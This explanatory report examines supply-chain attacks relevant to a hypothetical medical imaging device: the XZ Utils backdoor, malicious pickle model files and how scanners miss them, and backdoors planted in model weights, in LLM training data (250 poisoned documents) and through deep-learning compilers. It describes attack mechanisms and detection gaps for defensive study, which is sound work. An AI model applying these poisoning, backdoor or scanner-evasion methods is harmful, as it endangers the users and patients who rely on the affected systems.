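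In December 2022 Jia Tan set up the project's new home on GitHub, becoming an owner of it. Przymus and Durieux date the account's first release to the same month, while Cox dates it to early 2023. With Collin's approval, Jia Tan also replaced him as the contact for OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that fuzzes important open-source projects.

In June 2023 a new contributor called Hans Jansen offered a small speed improvement that used "ifunc", a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function, for example to suit the processor. The library makes this choice by running a little code while it loads, before the main program starts, and the backdoor later depended on running code this early. Google's testing service, OSS-Fuzz, couldn't test code that used ifunc, so Jia Tan asked Google to switch the feature off in its test builds. An automated check identified Jia Tan as an XZ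 maintainer and labelled the request ready to merge, and Google accepted it.

Przymus and Durieux leave open whether Jansen submitted the patches in good faith. Lins and colleagues report that the same account later pressed Debian to adopt the backdoored release, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

It is less clear what Collin should have noticed. He was an overworked volunteer, and his helper patiently reviewed code, answered questions and handled releases. Przymus and Durieux say that such behaviour is often indistinguishable from a keen, skilled contributor's. Cox estimates that two years of an engineer's time would have cost the attacker less than a million dollars, and the backdoor's code perhaps another million. He blames the underfunding of open source as much as any technical weakness.

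### Hidden in test data, switched on in the archive

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added two compressed files, which contained the backdoor in disguised form, to the project's folder of test data. A compression library needs odd and damaged files to test that it can handle them, and a reviewer can't check such files by reading them. Freund later noticed that none of the tests in the new release used the two files.

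Jia Tan put the test files straight into the main code without proposing them for review, as was common in small projects. A reviewer might have asked why someone had added test data without a test. Lins and colleagues suggest requiring a second person's approval before any change. Here that person would probably have been Collin, who would still have been looking at unreadable data from a colleague he trusted.

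The files did nothing until a build script unpacked them. The attacker kept that script out of the public GitHub repository, so anyone reading the code there would not have seen it. Projects like XZ publish each release as an archive containing the source code and some generated files, which make the software easier to compile. Jia Tan made the archive for version 5.6.0 by hand and added an altered copy of a standard build script called build-to-host.m4. Most distributions built XZ from the archive.

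When a distribution compiled the package, the altered script decoded one test file into a second script. The second script continued only if it was running on Linux with a 64-bit x86 processor and the standard GNU tools, during the build of a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format that Fedora and Red Hat use). It then decoded the other test file into precompiled machine code and linked it into liblzma. Freund thought the package-build condition was meant to frustrate investigators. A developer who compiled the same archive by hand would have got a clean library.

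Checking the download's checksum and signature didn't reveal the backdoor. Cox explains that Debian's stored checksums would have exposed any change to an existing version, so the attacker had to release a new version. Jia Tan signed the new archive with a genuine key, which he was entitled to do as a maintainer.

### What the backdoor would have allowed

Once sshd had loaded the altered library, the hidden code replaced the function that sshd uses to check a type of digital signature during login. The replacement searched the data sent by the connecting computer for a command authorised with the attacker's private key. If it found one, it ran the command with full administrator rights before the login was complete. For everyone else, sshd appeared to work as usual.

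The backdoor required the attacker's private key, so other criminals could not have used it even if they had known about it. Ordinary testing was also almost certain to miss it, because triggering it required a message that only the attacker could produce.

### Half a second

Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 on 24 February, according to Przymus and Durieux, though *Beneath the Mask* (2025) gives 23 February. The backdoor soon caused errors in Valgrind, a tool for finding memory faults. Jia Tan publicly discussed the problem, changed the two "test files", and released the repaired backdoor as a bug fix in version 5.6.1 on 9 March.

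Freund was running Debian's unstable version, which receives packages before ordinary users do. Over several weeks he saw Valgrind errors and noticed that logins were using too much processor time. A login attempt with a nonexistent username, which should have failed in 0.299 seconds, took 0.807 seconds. The hidden code spent the extra time searching memory for the functions it was designed to replace. Freund first suspected Debian's copy, then found the fault in XZ's own release.

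Przymus and Durieux date the discovery to 28 March, and Freund published his report the next day. Debian went back to an older version, stopped its builds and began rebuilding packages. Red Hat confirmed that the bad release had gone into the Fedora 40 beta and Rawhide, Fedora's development version. Linux Compatible also lists notices from Debian testing, Kali, Arch and Gentoo. The backdoor didn't work in every distribution that had the package, and Cox counts Arch, Gentoo and NixOS among those that escaped its effects.

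### Could a rebuild have exposed it?

A reproducible build gives identical output from identical source, so independent people can check that a program matches its source code. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) explains that this can expose an attack on the build machine. Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor, because two people who each built a Debian package from Jia Tan's archive could both have got the same backdoor, with matching results.

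The comparison has to include a build from a different copy of the source. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposed building XZ once from the maintainer's archive and once from GitHub's automatic snapshot, then comparing the two libraries. When Malka, a NixOS developer, tried this on the backdoored release, which NixOS had shipped, the libraries were identical.

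The build script had not modified the library because NixOS is neither Debian nor an RPM system. When Malka set the variable that marks an RPM build, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the other was 210. Comparing the two libraries works, but somebody would have had to do it where the backdoor was active.

A mismatch between a release archive and one built from the repository proves tampering only if the project can generate its archive reproducibly, as PostgreSQL does. The claim in *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) that such a mismatch would have proved tampering with XZ depends on this condition. Without reproducible generation, the differences are usually innocent and very large. Otto Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, examined a later, clean release for Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* and found that one generated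 file, absent from the repository, ran to 26,434 lines.

Some packagers already compared archives with repositories in 2024. A contributor to the Debian mailing list (2024) wrote that he usually did and had assumed others had tools for it. But Kekäläinen doubts the check would have caught Jia Tan. Archives often contain new build files, whose code is always hard to read. The only odd detail he could find was a version number of 30 where about 3 was normal. He concludes that reasonable effort would not have exposed the backdoor.

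*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) instead restricts what each stage of a build may read. Compiling a library should not require its test data, so this restriction would have stopped the script from reaching the code hidden there. The restriction would still apply if an attacker put the script in the public repository, in which case comparing archives would reveal no difference.

Researchers have also used language models to look for the backdoor. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 compared the compiled library from version 5.6.0 with an older one and correctly classified the changes as malicious. GPT-5 also reached the right answer using summaries written by a smaller model, but the smaller model classified the changes as harmless when given the same summaries. The XZ attack was already famous, so GPT-5's training data may have included accounts of it.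 A backdoor that nobody has written about would be a fairer test.

### Openness or luck?

Some people take the case as proof that open source works. Freund had no role in XZ, yet he could inspect its code, compare the archive with the repository and publish the evidence. Another developer had already extracted the hidden code for him, and a third wrote a script to detect affected systems. Within hours, Delalande (2024, *Re*) replied to Freund's report, pointing out that the same person was involved in changes proposed for the Linux kernel. When GitHub closed the XZ repository, the links in the report stopped working, and Patrakov (2024, *Re*) replaced them with links to a public copy. A customer of a closed product could have done little of this. Kekäläinen goes further and argues that only open-source software deserves trust, because outsiders can't audit anything else.

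But Freund's investigation started with a slow login rather than with anyone reading code, even though the disguised files had been public for weeks. A user of a closed product might also have noticed the slow login. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that only luck and manual review stopped known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects. They built a tool to detect such changes automatically, and estimate that it would probably have prevented three past incidents, which don't include XZ.

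Luck explains the start of the discovery better than openness does. Freund's suspicion didn't come from the public source code, although access to the code let him prove it within days. Debian's unstable version also helped, since it exists partly so that experienced users can find problems before everyone else gets them. But users can only find problems with noticeable effects, and a more efficient backdoor might not have slowed logins enough to attract attention.

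Cox asks how likely it is that people would find the first major attack of this kind by accident within weeks. He suggests that they were either extremely lucky or have missed others. If such accidents expose one hidden backdoor in ten, one discovery would suggest that about nine others are still in place, but if they expose nine in ten, there may be none. A single case can't settle which figure is closer, and a lack of further discoveries could mean that other attackers have kept their backdoors hidden.

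XZ is better maintained as a result of the attack. Przymus and Durieux report that Collin checked almost three years of Jia Tan's work, that a long-standing contributor became a second maintainer, and that the project is now more active than before the attacker arrived. These improvements took a worldwide scandal, and most projects with one tired volunteer will never get that much attention.

### A hypothetical: fifteen years in a hospital

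Nobody has reported the XZ backdoor in a medical device. But if Freund had ignored the delay, version 5.6.1 could have gone into a stable Debian release, and the company with the contouring program could have used that release for a sealed workstation with an x86-64 processor. Its engineers would service the workstation through OpenSSH, and the hospital would expect to keep it for fifteen years.

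The company's tests would compare the organ outlines with correct ones and show no errors. A vulnerability scanner would find no entry for the library. Freund knew how fast logins had been before the update, but the first model of a new workstation has no earlier version whose login times could be compared. An engineer who logged in twice a year would be unlikely to notice a half-second delay.

If somebody exposed the backdoor three years later, the company would need a list of every workstation containing version 5.6.1. It would also need to know how it had built the library, because a copy compiled outside Debian's packaging system might be harmless. Then it would have to test a replacement and get hospitals to install it. Finding out whether anyone had used the backdoor would be harder, because the attacker's commands ran before login was complete and might not appear in a record of successful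 logins.

The backdoor would not have worked on many embedded products. It needed a particular type of processor, a Debian or RPM build and an altered sshd, and small controllers often lack at least one of these. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* describes liblzma itself as present on everything from servers to embedded controllers. The attacker would also have needed a network route to the workstation. A hospital's firewall should block connections from outside, but an intruder who already controlled another computer in the hospital could get around the firewall.

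The attacker could use administrator rights to stop the workstation with one command. Moving the outline of a spinal cord by a centimetre while keeping it plausible would be harder, because the attacker would have to understand the contouring software and get the change past the clinician who checks each outline.

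## How can a machine-learning model file run an attacker's code?

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but the most common way of saving models in Python also stores instructions in the file. Python carries out these instructions when it opens the file, so anyone who can write them can run code on the computer of whoever loads the model.

This format, called pickle, comes with Python. Programs use it to save objects more complicated than a list of numbers, with parts, settings and links to other objects. A pickle file records the steps needed to rebuild the object. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that Python follows these steps on a small virtual machine with its own instruction set. The machine keeps its working data on a stack, a pile where items are added and removed at the top.

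Suppose a program saves the date of a CT scan, 3 March 2026. In simplified form, the pickle file contains these instructions:

1. Find the function called "date" in Python's datetime module and put it on the stack.
2. Put the numbers 2026, 3 and 3 on the stack as a bundle.
3. Call the function with that bundle, and put the result on the stack in their place.
4. Stop, and give the program whatever is on top.

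The format also allows functions that don't make dates. If someone changed "date" to "print" and the numbers to the word "hello", loading the file would display "hello". An attacker would choose a function that runs system commands. That function is already on the victim's computer, so the file needs to contain only the function's name and some text to pass to it.

The function also runs before the program receives the loaded object, so inspecting and rejecting that object cannot prevent the function from running.

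The danger was well known when PyTorch adopted pickle as its official model format in 2018. Liu and colleagues say this decision effectively made pickle the industry standard. Pickle was compact and efficient, and could save a model's structure together with its weights. The danger mattered less when people mainly loaded files they had saved themselves, but Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, now hosts more than 2.5 million, most from people the user has never met.

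### What the scanners missed

Model hubs try to protect users with scanners that read a pickle file without loading it and look for suspicious function names. Liu and colleagues built a tool, PickleCloak, to find gaps in these scanners. They tested the open-source scanners PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, and an online scanner from the security company Protect AI.

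A scanner has to find the pickle data in a model file before it can check it. This can be hard because model files are often archives or compressed files with other files inside, and frameworks still accept old formats long after they stop producing them. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which an ordinary loading command could end up loading pickle data, spread over NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo. When they put the same easily recognised malicious command at the end of each route, all four scanners they tested missed it on 19 of the 22. They also found nine ways to make a scanner fail with an error on a file that a framework would still load, and seven of these worked against all four scanners.

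The scanner then has to recognise a dangerous function. In Python's standard library and three popular packages, Liu and colleagues found 133 functions that an attacker could use. Most could run code or read or write files. Protect AI's scanner did best but missed 89% of the functions, and the others missed nearly all. Finding such functions takes little expert labour. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote working demonstrations for 104 of the 133, and the researchers found the other 29 by hand.

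These results arise because most of the scanners use a list of forbidden functions. Python has only a few functions whose purpose is to run arbitrary commands, but many other functions call one of them internally. A complete list would need every such function in every package the victim might have installed. Two of the three packages that Liu and colleagues searched, NumPy and SymPy, are dependencies of PyTorch, so an attacker can expect to find them on a PyTorch user's computer.

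A list of permitted functions avoids that problem, since any function not on it counts as suspicious. But harmless models also need unlisted functions, and frameworks keep adding new ones. Hugging Face combines both kinds of list and leaves users to judge the functions on neither. Liu and colleagues expect users to stop reading warnings about these functions after enough false alarms. Even a careful user may not recognise a threat, because many of the 133 functions have harmless-sounding names.

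Protect AI improved its scanner after receiving some of the findings. The Keras team closed one loading route, but the team behind TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models, considered a similar route an intended feature. NVIDIA, which maintains NeMo, fixed one of two reported routes and delayed fixing the other for a year because closing it would have made the software unusable.

### Another test in 2026

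In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) inserted malicious instructions into 1,000 harmless models from Hugging Face in three ways, producing 3,000 malicious files. They ran five tools on these files and on 3,000 other popular models that they presumed harmless.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files flagged (of 3,000) | Harmless files flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | list of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
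| ModelScan | list of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | list of permitted functions, with further analysis | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | list of permitted functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | loads the file and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

Pradhan and colleagues report that their most successful attack evaded detection in 63% of tests. That figure is an average across several tools, including some that never detected the attack and one, Fickling, that always did. But Fickling also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so it is of little practical use.

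They also tested 57 of the PickleCloak files against current versions of the tools. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loading caught all 57, ModelTracer caught 45, PickleScan caught 7 and ModelScan caught none. Public disclosure had therefore done little to improve the two open-source scanners that rely on blocklists, although Protect AI's scanner flagged a PickleCloak example on Hugging Face.

The attack that got past restricted loading works only if the victim first installs a tampered Python package, which replaces a permitted function with a malicious version of the same name. Restricted loading flagged only 39 of the 1,000 files that used this attack. But an attacker who can get a victim to install a package can already run code on that computer, so the low detection rate overstates the danger added by the model file. The file mainly helps hide the attack by splitting it between two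 downloads, as DevGating did.

The other two attacks work only if the victim switches off restricted loading. Pradhan and colleagues note that some honest publishers, including Ultralytics, also require users to do this, so being asked to wouldn't necessarily arouse suspicion.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

People have found malicious model files outside laboratories too. Pradhan and colleagues report that the MalHug project scanned about 760,000 models on Hugging Face and identified 91 as malicious. ModelTracer's developers scanned 12,793 models and found 14 malicious ones.

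These counts don't distinguish criminals' files from the dangerous models that security researchers upload to demonstrate an attack or test the site's scanners. Pradhan and colleagues named theirs "dont_download_this", and an earlier demonstration by another researcher only creates an empty file called HACKED. A detector that looks for models that run commands will flag such tests as well as real attacks. There is some evidence of criminal use. Liu and colleagues cite phishing through pickle files on Hugging Face, and Pradhan and colleagues cite reports of models that stole data or compromised users' computers. Neither paper separates the 91 files into tests and attacks.

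The malicious files found so far are mostly crude. When Pradhan and colleagues ran 85 of MalHug's files through PickleScan and ModelScan, each scanner caught 84, because the files used well-known forbidden functions. Real attackers may not have needed anything better yet, or detectors may be finding the crude files and missing the others. A collection assembled by a detector can't show which is true.

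If about one model in 8,350 is malicious, as MalHug's count suggests, a tool that flags 94% of harmless models would produce roughly 7,900 false alarms for every malicious file. Restricted loading would produce about 150 at the 1.8% rate found in the 2026 test. However, that test used popular text-generation models. In another sample that Pradhan and colleagues cite, restricted loading rejected 219 of 1,496 models, or nearly 15%, because they used functions that weren't on its list.

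### The flaws in MONAI

In September 2025, the MONAI project disclosed two places where its medical-imaging framework loaded pickle files without restriction. These were vulnerabilities rather than planted code, but an attacker could use a malicious file to exploit either one and run commands.

One case involved checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save while training a model. To save time and money, a team can download someone else's checkpoint and continue training from there. According to GitHub's *MONAI* (2025), the MONAI framework used restricted loading in one part of its code but not when it loaded checkpoints. In the demonstration, the command hidden in the file ran before MONAI stopped with an error because the file lacked the weights it expected.

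The other flaw could be exploited through a dataset, without a model. GitHub's *Monai* (2025) explains that MONAI automatically unpickled certain dataset entries while grouping the data into batches. A hospital team that trained its own model from scratch could therefore have run an attacker's code by using a dataset from an untrusted source. The advisory also warns that medical professionals may not pay enough attention to security when they use the project.

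MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.1* lists fixes for both, but other unsafe uses of pickle remained. On 7 April 2026, GitLab's *MONAI* (2026) listed one in Auto3DSeg, a part of the framework that automates building models for outlining anatomy. It referred readers to version 1.5.2, released in January, but that version still had the flaw. SecureLayer7's *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)* reports that the relevant file had not changed since July 2024, and that the advisory wrongly treated the fix for a different flaw as a fix for this one.

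MONAI properly fixed the problem in version 1.6.0, released on 11 June (MONAI, 2026). *What's new in 1.6.0* says that Auto3DSeg now saves its work as JSON, a text format that stores data and can't call functions, though users can turn pickle back on. The release also turned off pickle by default in MONAI's reader for NumPy files. Kodem, a security company, says the project had overlooked this reader when it made other parts safer.

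None of these advisories reports an attack on a hospital or device maker, but they show how the contouring company could have been misled while following good practice. If it had upgraded to 1.5.2 and its vulnerability scanner had relied on the April advisory, the scanner would have reported the Auto3DSeg flaw as fixed.

### Safer ways to load a model

The simplest remedy is a format with no instructions in it. A file in the safetensors format begins with a description of each block of numbers (its name, shape and location in the file), followed by the numbers themselves. Loading the file copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to name a function, so nobody has to guess which functions a scanner should flag as dangerous.

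Liu and colleagues encourage publishers to use safetensors but report that pickle still dominates. Replacing it would take time and coordination across many projects. Safetensors also stores only the weights, and some models come with Python code that builds or loads them. A user who runs that code is trusting its author, however the weights are stored.

For files that are still pickles, PyTorch offers a restricted loading setting, "weights_only", which refuses any function outside a short list needed to rebuild a model's weights. PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. In April 2025 GitHub (2025) published a finding by the researcher Ji'an Zhou that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 2.5.1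 as affected. ShadowPickle was therefore not the first attack to get past restricted loading, although Pradhan and colleagues believed it was.

The flaw also made fixes in other projects ineffective. vLLM, a program for running language models, had tried to block malicious model files by turning on restricted loading. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* says that this did not protect users of older PyTorch versions.

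PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made restricted loading the default. Some software turns restricted loading off again. NeMo does so because it can't load its own models otherwise. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) reported a second flaw, also found by Zhou, that could let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code as a result. NixOS's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* lists 2.10.0 as the first safe version.

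Restricted loading is much safer than unrestricted loading, but it needs regular updates, and makers of safety-critical products often avoid changing software they have already tested. For example, MONAI 1.5.1 supported PyTorch only up to 2.8. A company that kept its product on those two versions would have had MONAI's September repairs, but the checkpoint repair depended on restricted loading, which would have had a known flaw from January.

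Isolation limits the damage even if nobody recognises the attack. A developer can load an unknown model on a disposable computer with no network connection, passwords or signing keys, so that malicious code can't steal credentials or send data to the attacker. Seeing nothing suspicious there is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Pradhan and colleagues note that malicious code may detect such a machine and stay inactive.

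The protection also ends when the model leaves the disposable computer. If the contouring company tests a pickle in isolation and then ships the same pickle, every hospital workstation that loads it will run its instructions again. It would be safer to extract the weights on the isolated machine, save them as safetensors, and ship only that file, so that the workstations have no pickle to load. But malicious code that ran during the conversion could have changed the weights before they were saved.

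A safe file format doesn't show whether a model's weights are right. Someone can train a model to outline the spinal cord correctly on most scans but misplace the outline by a centimetre on scans with a particular mark, then save it as a valid safetensors file. A signature could only confirm who published the file, and a pickle scanner would find nothing because the fault would be in the weights, not in code.

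## Can training data, model weights or a model compiler hide a fault that testing misses?

The trigger for a backdoor in a model's weights might be a sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern in a scan or a phrase in a question. Without the trigger, the model answers correctly, so it passes ordinary tests. A careful reader might find the extra instructions that make up a backdoor in a program, but a model's backdoor is spread through the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and a person can tell little from reading those numbers.

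*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration, and researchers still use it as a starting point. The paper describes a user who pays someone else to train a model, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it does well on private test images. The model in the paper found traffic signs in photographs from a car's camera and sorted them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings.

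To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the training images, pasted a small picture near the bottom of each stop sign, and relabelled those signs as speed limits. Then they trained the model in the usual way, by adjusting its weights to reduce its total error. With the altered images included, that total is

error on ordinary images with correct labels + error on triggered images with the attacker's label.

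A model whose weights make both parts of the training loss small reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads signs with the sticker in the way the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Model | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not tested |
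| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used a single photograph, and the model's output did not control a car.

The averages make these models look better than they were. The model triggered by the bomb lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, so a buyer who set a minimum accuracy for each type of sign might have rejected it. Later attacks have been harder to detect.

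Retraining didn't remove the backdoor either. Developers often take a public model and retrain only its last layers for a new task, which saves time and data. When Gu and colleagues did this with clean images of Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on ordinary signs, slightly better than a model without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the model without the backdoor. When they strengthened the connections that responded to the trigger before handing the model over, that score fell to 45.1%, though the model also lost some accuracy on ordinary signs. The contouring company could therefore inherit a backdoor from a downloaded model even if every scan it trained on was sound.

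### Cones, delivery riders and X-rays

Recent attacks on driving software use triggers that look normal on a road. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used mud patches and traffic cones as triggers. In four real driving scenes, a cone set off the backdoor from different positions and angles.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) examines segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of an image to a category such as road, car or pedestrian. Contouring a scan is the same kind of task. A printed pattern on the road surface could make the model detect an object that isn't there. Another version of the attack works only when the pattern is on a particular object, such as the back of a red car, so a tester who had the right pattern might still miss the fault by putting it in the wrong place.

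*BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a "world model", which takes a few frames of video and predicts the next ones so that another program can plan the car's path. In the poisoned training clips, a delivery rider in yellow appears in the early frames and is missing from the later ones. The model learns to predict a clear road when such a rider appears, and the planner steers by that prediction. The rider is the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to place anything at the scene.

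These experiments show that a trigger can make individual components fail, but a complete car might not crash, because it may have other sensors whose readings contradict the camera's. The models that interpret those sensors can have backdoors too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists attacks on models that interpret lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and reports that nobody has proposed a defence designed for them.

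In medical imaging, some attacks leave the main model unchanged. Hospitals can adapt a large pre-trained model to a new task by training only a short "prompt", a set of numbers placed before the names of the possible diagnoses. BAPLe, an attack published in 2024, plants a backdoor in the prompt and uses faint noise in the image as the trigger. It succeeded more than 90% of the time. A hospital could send clean images to a training service and get back a backdoored prompt.

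In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) moved such prompts between four medical models and tested them on six sets of chest X-rays and tissue slides. The backdoor often survived, though how well it did depended on the direction of the move and on the images. Switching models is therefore an unreliable precaution if the hospital keeps the same prompt.

The attacker still has to add the noise to a patient's image, which would usually require access to the hospital's systems. Someone with that access could do harm without a backdoor, for instance by falsifying the scan, but a clinician might notice a falsified scan and can't see the noise.

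### How many tests would it take?

Suppose a trigger turns up in a fraction p of the inputs from which a company draws its tests, and the company runs n independent tests. By the same arithmetic as for the contouring tool's 1,500 dependencies, the chance that at least one test includes the trigger is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a million and n is 100,000, the chance that at least one test includes the trigger is about 9.5%. Raising it to 95% would take roughly 3 million tests. The contouring company might have 2,000 scans that clinicians have outlined by hand, which would give it a 0.2% chance. If the trigger never occurs in the inputs the company draws from, p is zero, and the chance stays at zero however many tests it runs.

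Even these figures overstate how well testing works. Scans from one hospital, made on one machine, aren't independent, so 2,000 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller independent sample. The company would also have to notice the failure. If an honest model is wrong 1% of the time, 100,000 tests produce about 1,000 errors, and one more caused by a trigger would not stand out.

Safety engineers often use the failure rate in realistic tests to predict the failure rate in service. This works for accidental faults if the tests resemble normal use. An attacker can make the prediction wrong by marking every stop sign along a chosen street with a sticker that appears in none of the test images.

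The attacker faces a trade-off, though. A trigger that occurs naturally, like the delivery rider, does harm without further effort from the attacker, but it can also appear during testing, especially in a city where many riders wear yellow. A secret pattern is much less likely to appear in tests, but somebody has to put it in front of the camera or into the scan.

### A few hundred documents

The traffic-sign attackers controlled the whole training process, but an attacker who controls only a little of the training data can also plant a backdoor. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, mostly from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make larger models safer because they train on more of it.

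Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

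The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every model size tested, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads).

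The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into a safe assistant. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The behaviours they planted were simple, and their largest model was small compared with commercial ones. The study does not show that 250 altered scans could corrupt a contouring model, which learns differently and from far fewer examples.

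In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical articles, instead of secret phrases, to The Pile, a public collection of training text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used a language model to write 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the poisoned model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

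Unlike a backdoor, this fault needs no secret phrase to trigger it, so a tester who asked enough questions about vaccines could find the false claims. The benchmarks missed them because their questions covered other topics. The experiment measured what the models wrote, not whether a doctor would believe it or a patient would come to harm.

An attacker who can edit a finished model doesn't need to touch its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that inserts false medical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The attack was tested with a set of 1,025 such facts, and the model did as well as before on other medical tasks. Anyone who can replace a file on a model hub could distribute a model altered in this way.

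### An honest compiler and a clean model

Companies often run a finished model through a deep-learning compiler before installing it on a device. The compiler translates the model from a framework such as PyTorch into machine code for a particular processor. It first lays the model out as a graph of operations and merges neighbouring ones to save time. Then it arranges the calculations to suit the hardware. For example, it might replace

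((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) ÷ √1 with 0.1 × x + 0.2.

Computers round the result of each step in a calculation, so changing the number or order of steps can change the last digits of the answer, even when the two versions are equal on paper. On most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found small differences between a model's outputs before and after compilation with every compiler they tried. On 100 randomly chosen images per model, the differences were below a millionth and never changed the model's answer. They then asked whether an attacker could design a model whose answer would change when it was compiled.

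In this scenario, the attacker publishes a model on a public site. The victim downloads it, checks its accuracy, scans it for backdoors, compiles it and installs it. The attacker then presents the trigger. The attacker has to know or guess which compiler the victim will use. That compiler is the official, unmodified version, unlike in Ken Thompson's attack, which hid a backdoor in the compiler itself.

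The attack exploits a common part of neural networks, the activation layer, which in its simplest form blocks values below a threshold and passes on the rest. Suppose the attacker sets the threshold at 0.5, and the trigger causes a value inside the model to reach 0.4999999 in the original and 0.5000001 in the compiled version. The original blocks the value, but the compiled version passes it on to later layers, which the attacker has trained to respond with a chosen answer. Ordinary images never bring the value near the threshold, so both versions treat them alike.

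Chen and colleagues tested six image-recognition models with three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime), on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. The trigger worked no better than chance before compilation, but afterwards it produced the attacker's answer for 96.6% to 100% of images (the paper's abstract gives 100%). The compiled and uncompiled versions of each model gave the same answer for at least 99.9% of ordinary images. The attack also worked with two other compilers and on two language models.

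In a further experiment, the backdoor targeted one combination of compiler and hardware. It worked 99.8% of the time on that combination and no better than chance on five others. A laboratory that compiled the model for a different processor could have tested it with the actual trigger and seen nothing wrong.

The image models were small and classified tiny photographs, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a large model that outlines organs. Either way, a device maker should test the compiled model on the hardware it will ship, because the compiled model is different software from the original. Those tests would still expose this attack only if they included the trigger. Tool qualification may not help much either, since the compiler is working as its designers intended.

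Chen and colleagues also tested 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them, meaning patterns that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original. Nobody had planted these triggers. The researchers found them by searching for images on which a model was almost exactly undecided between two answers, so a tiny rounding difference would change its answer. The result shows that a compiler can change a popular model's answers, but it isn't evidence that the 31 models have backdoors.

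### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is a mathematical limit to what even better detectors can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make the model approve any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

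They gave two ways to build such a model, with different guarantees.

| | Backdoor based on digital signatures | Backdoor based on random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models it applies to | any classifier | two simple types, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker changes | the finished model | only the random numbers used in training |
| What the defender may examine | the model's answers to any inputs | the whole model, its training data and the random numbers |
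| Unproved assumption | nobody can forge the signatures | no efficient algorithm solves certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in networks |

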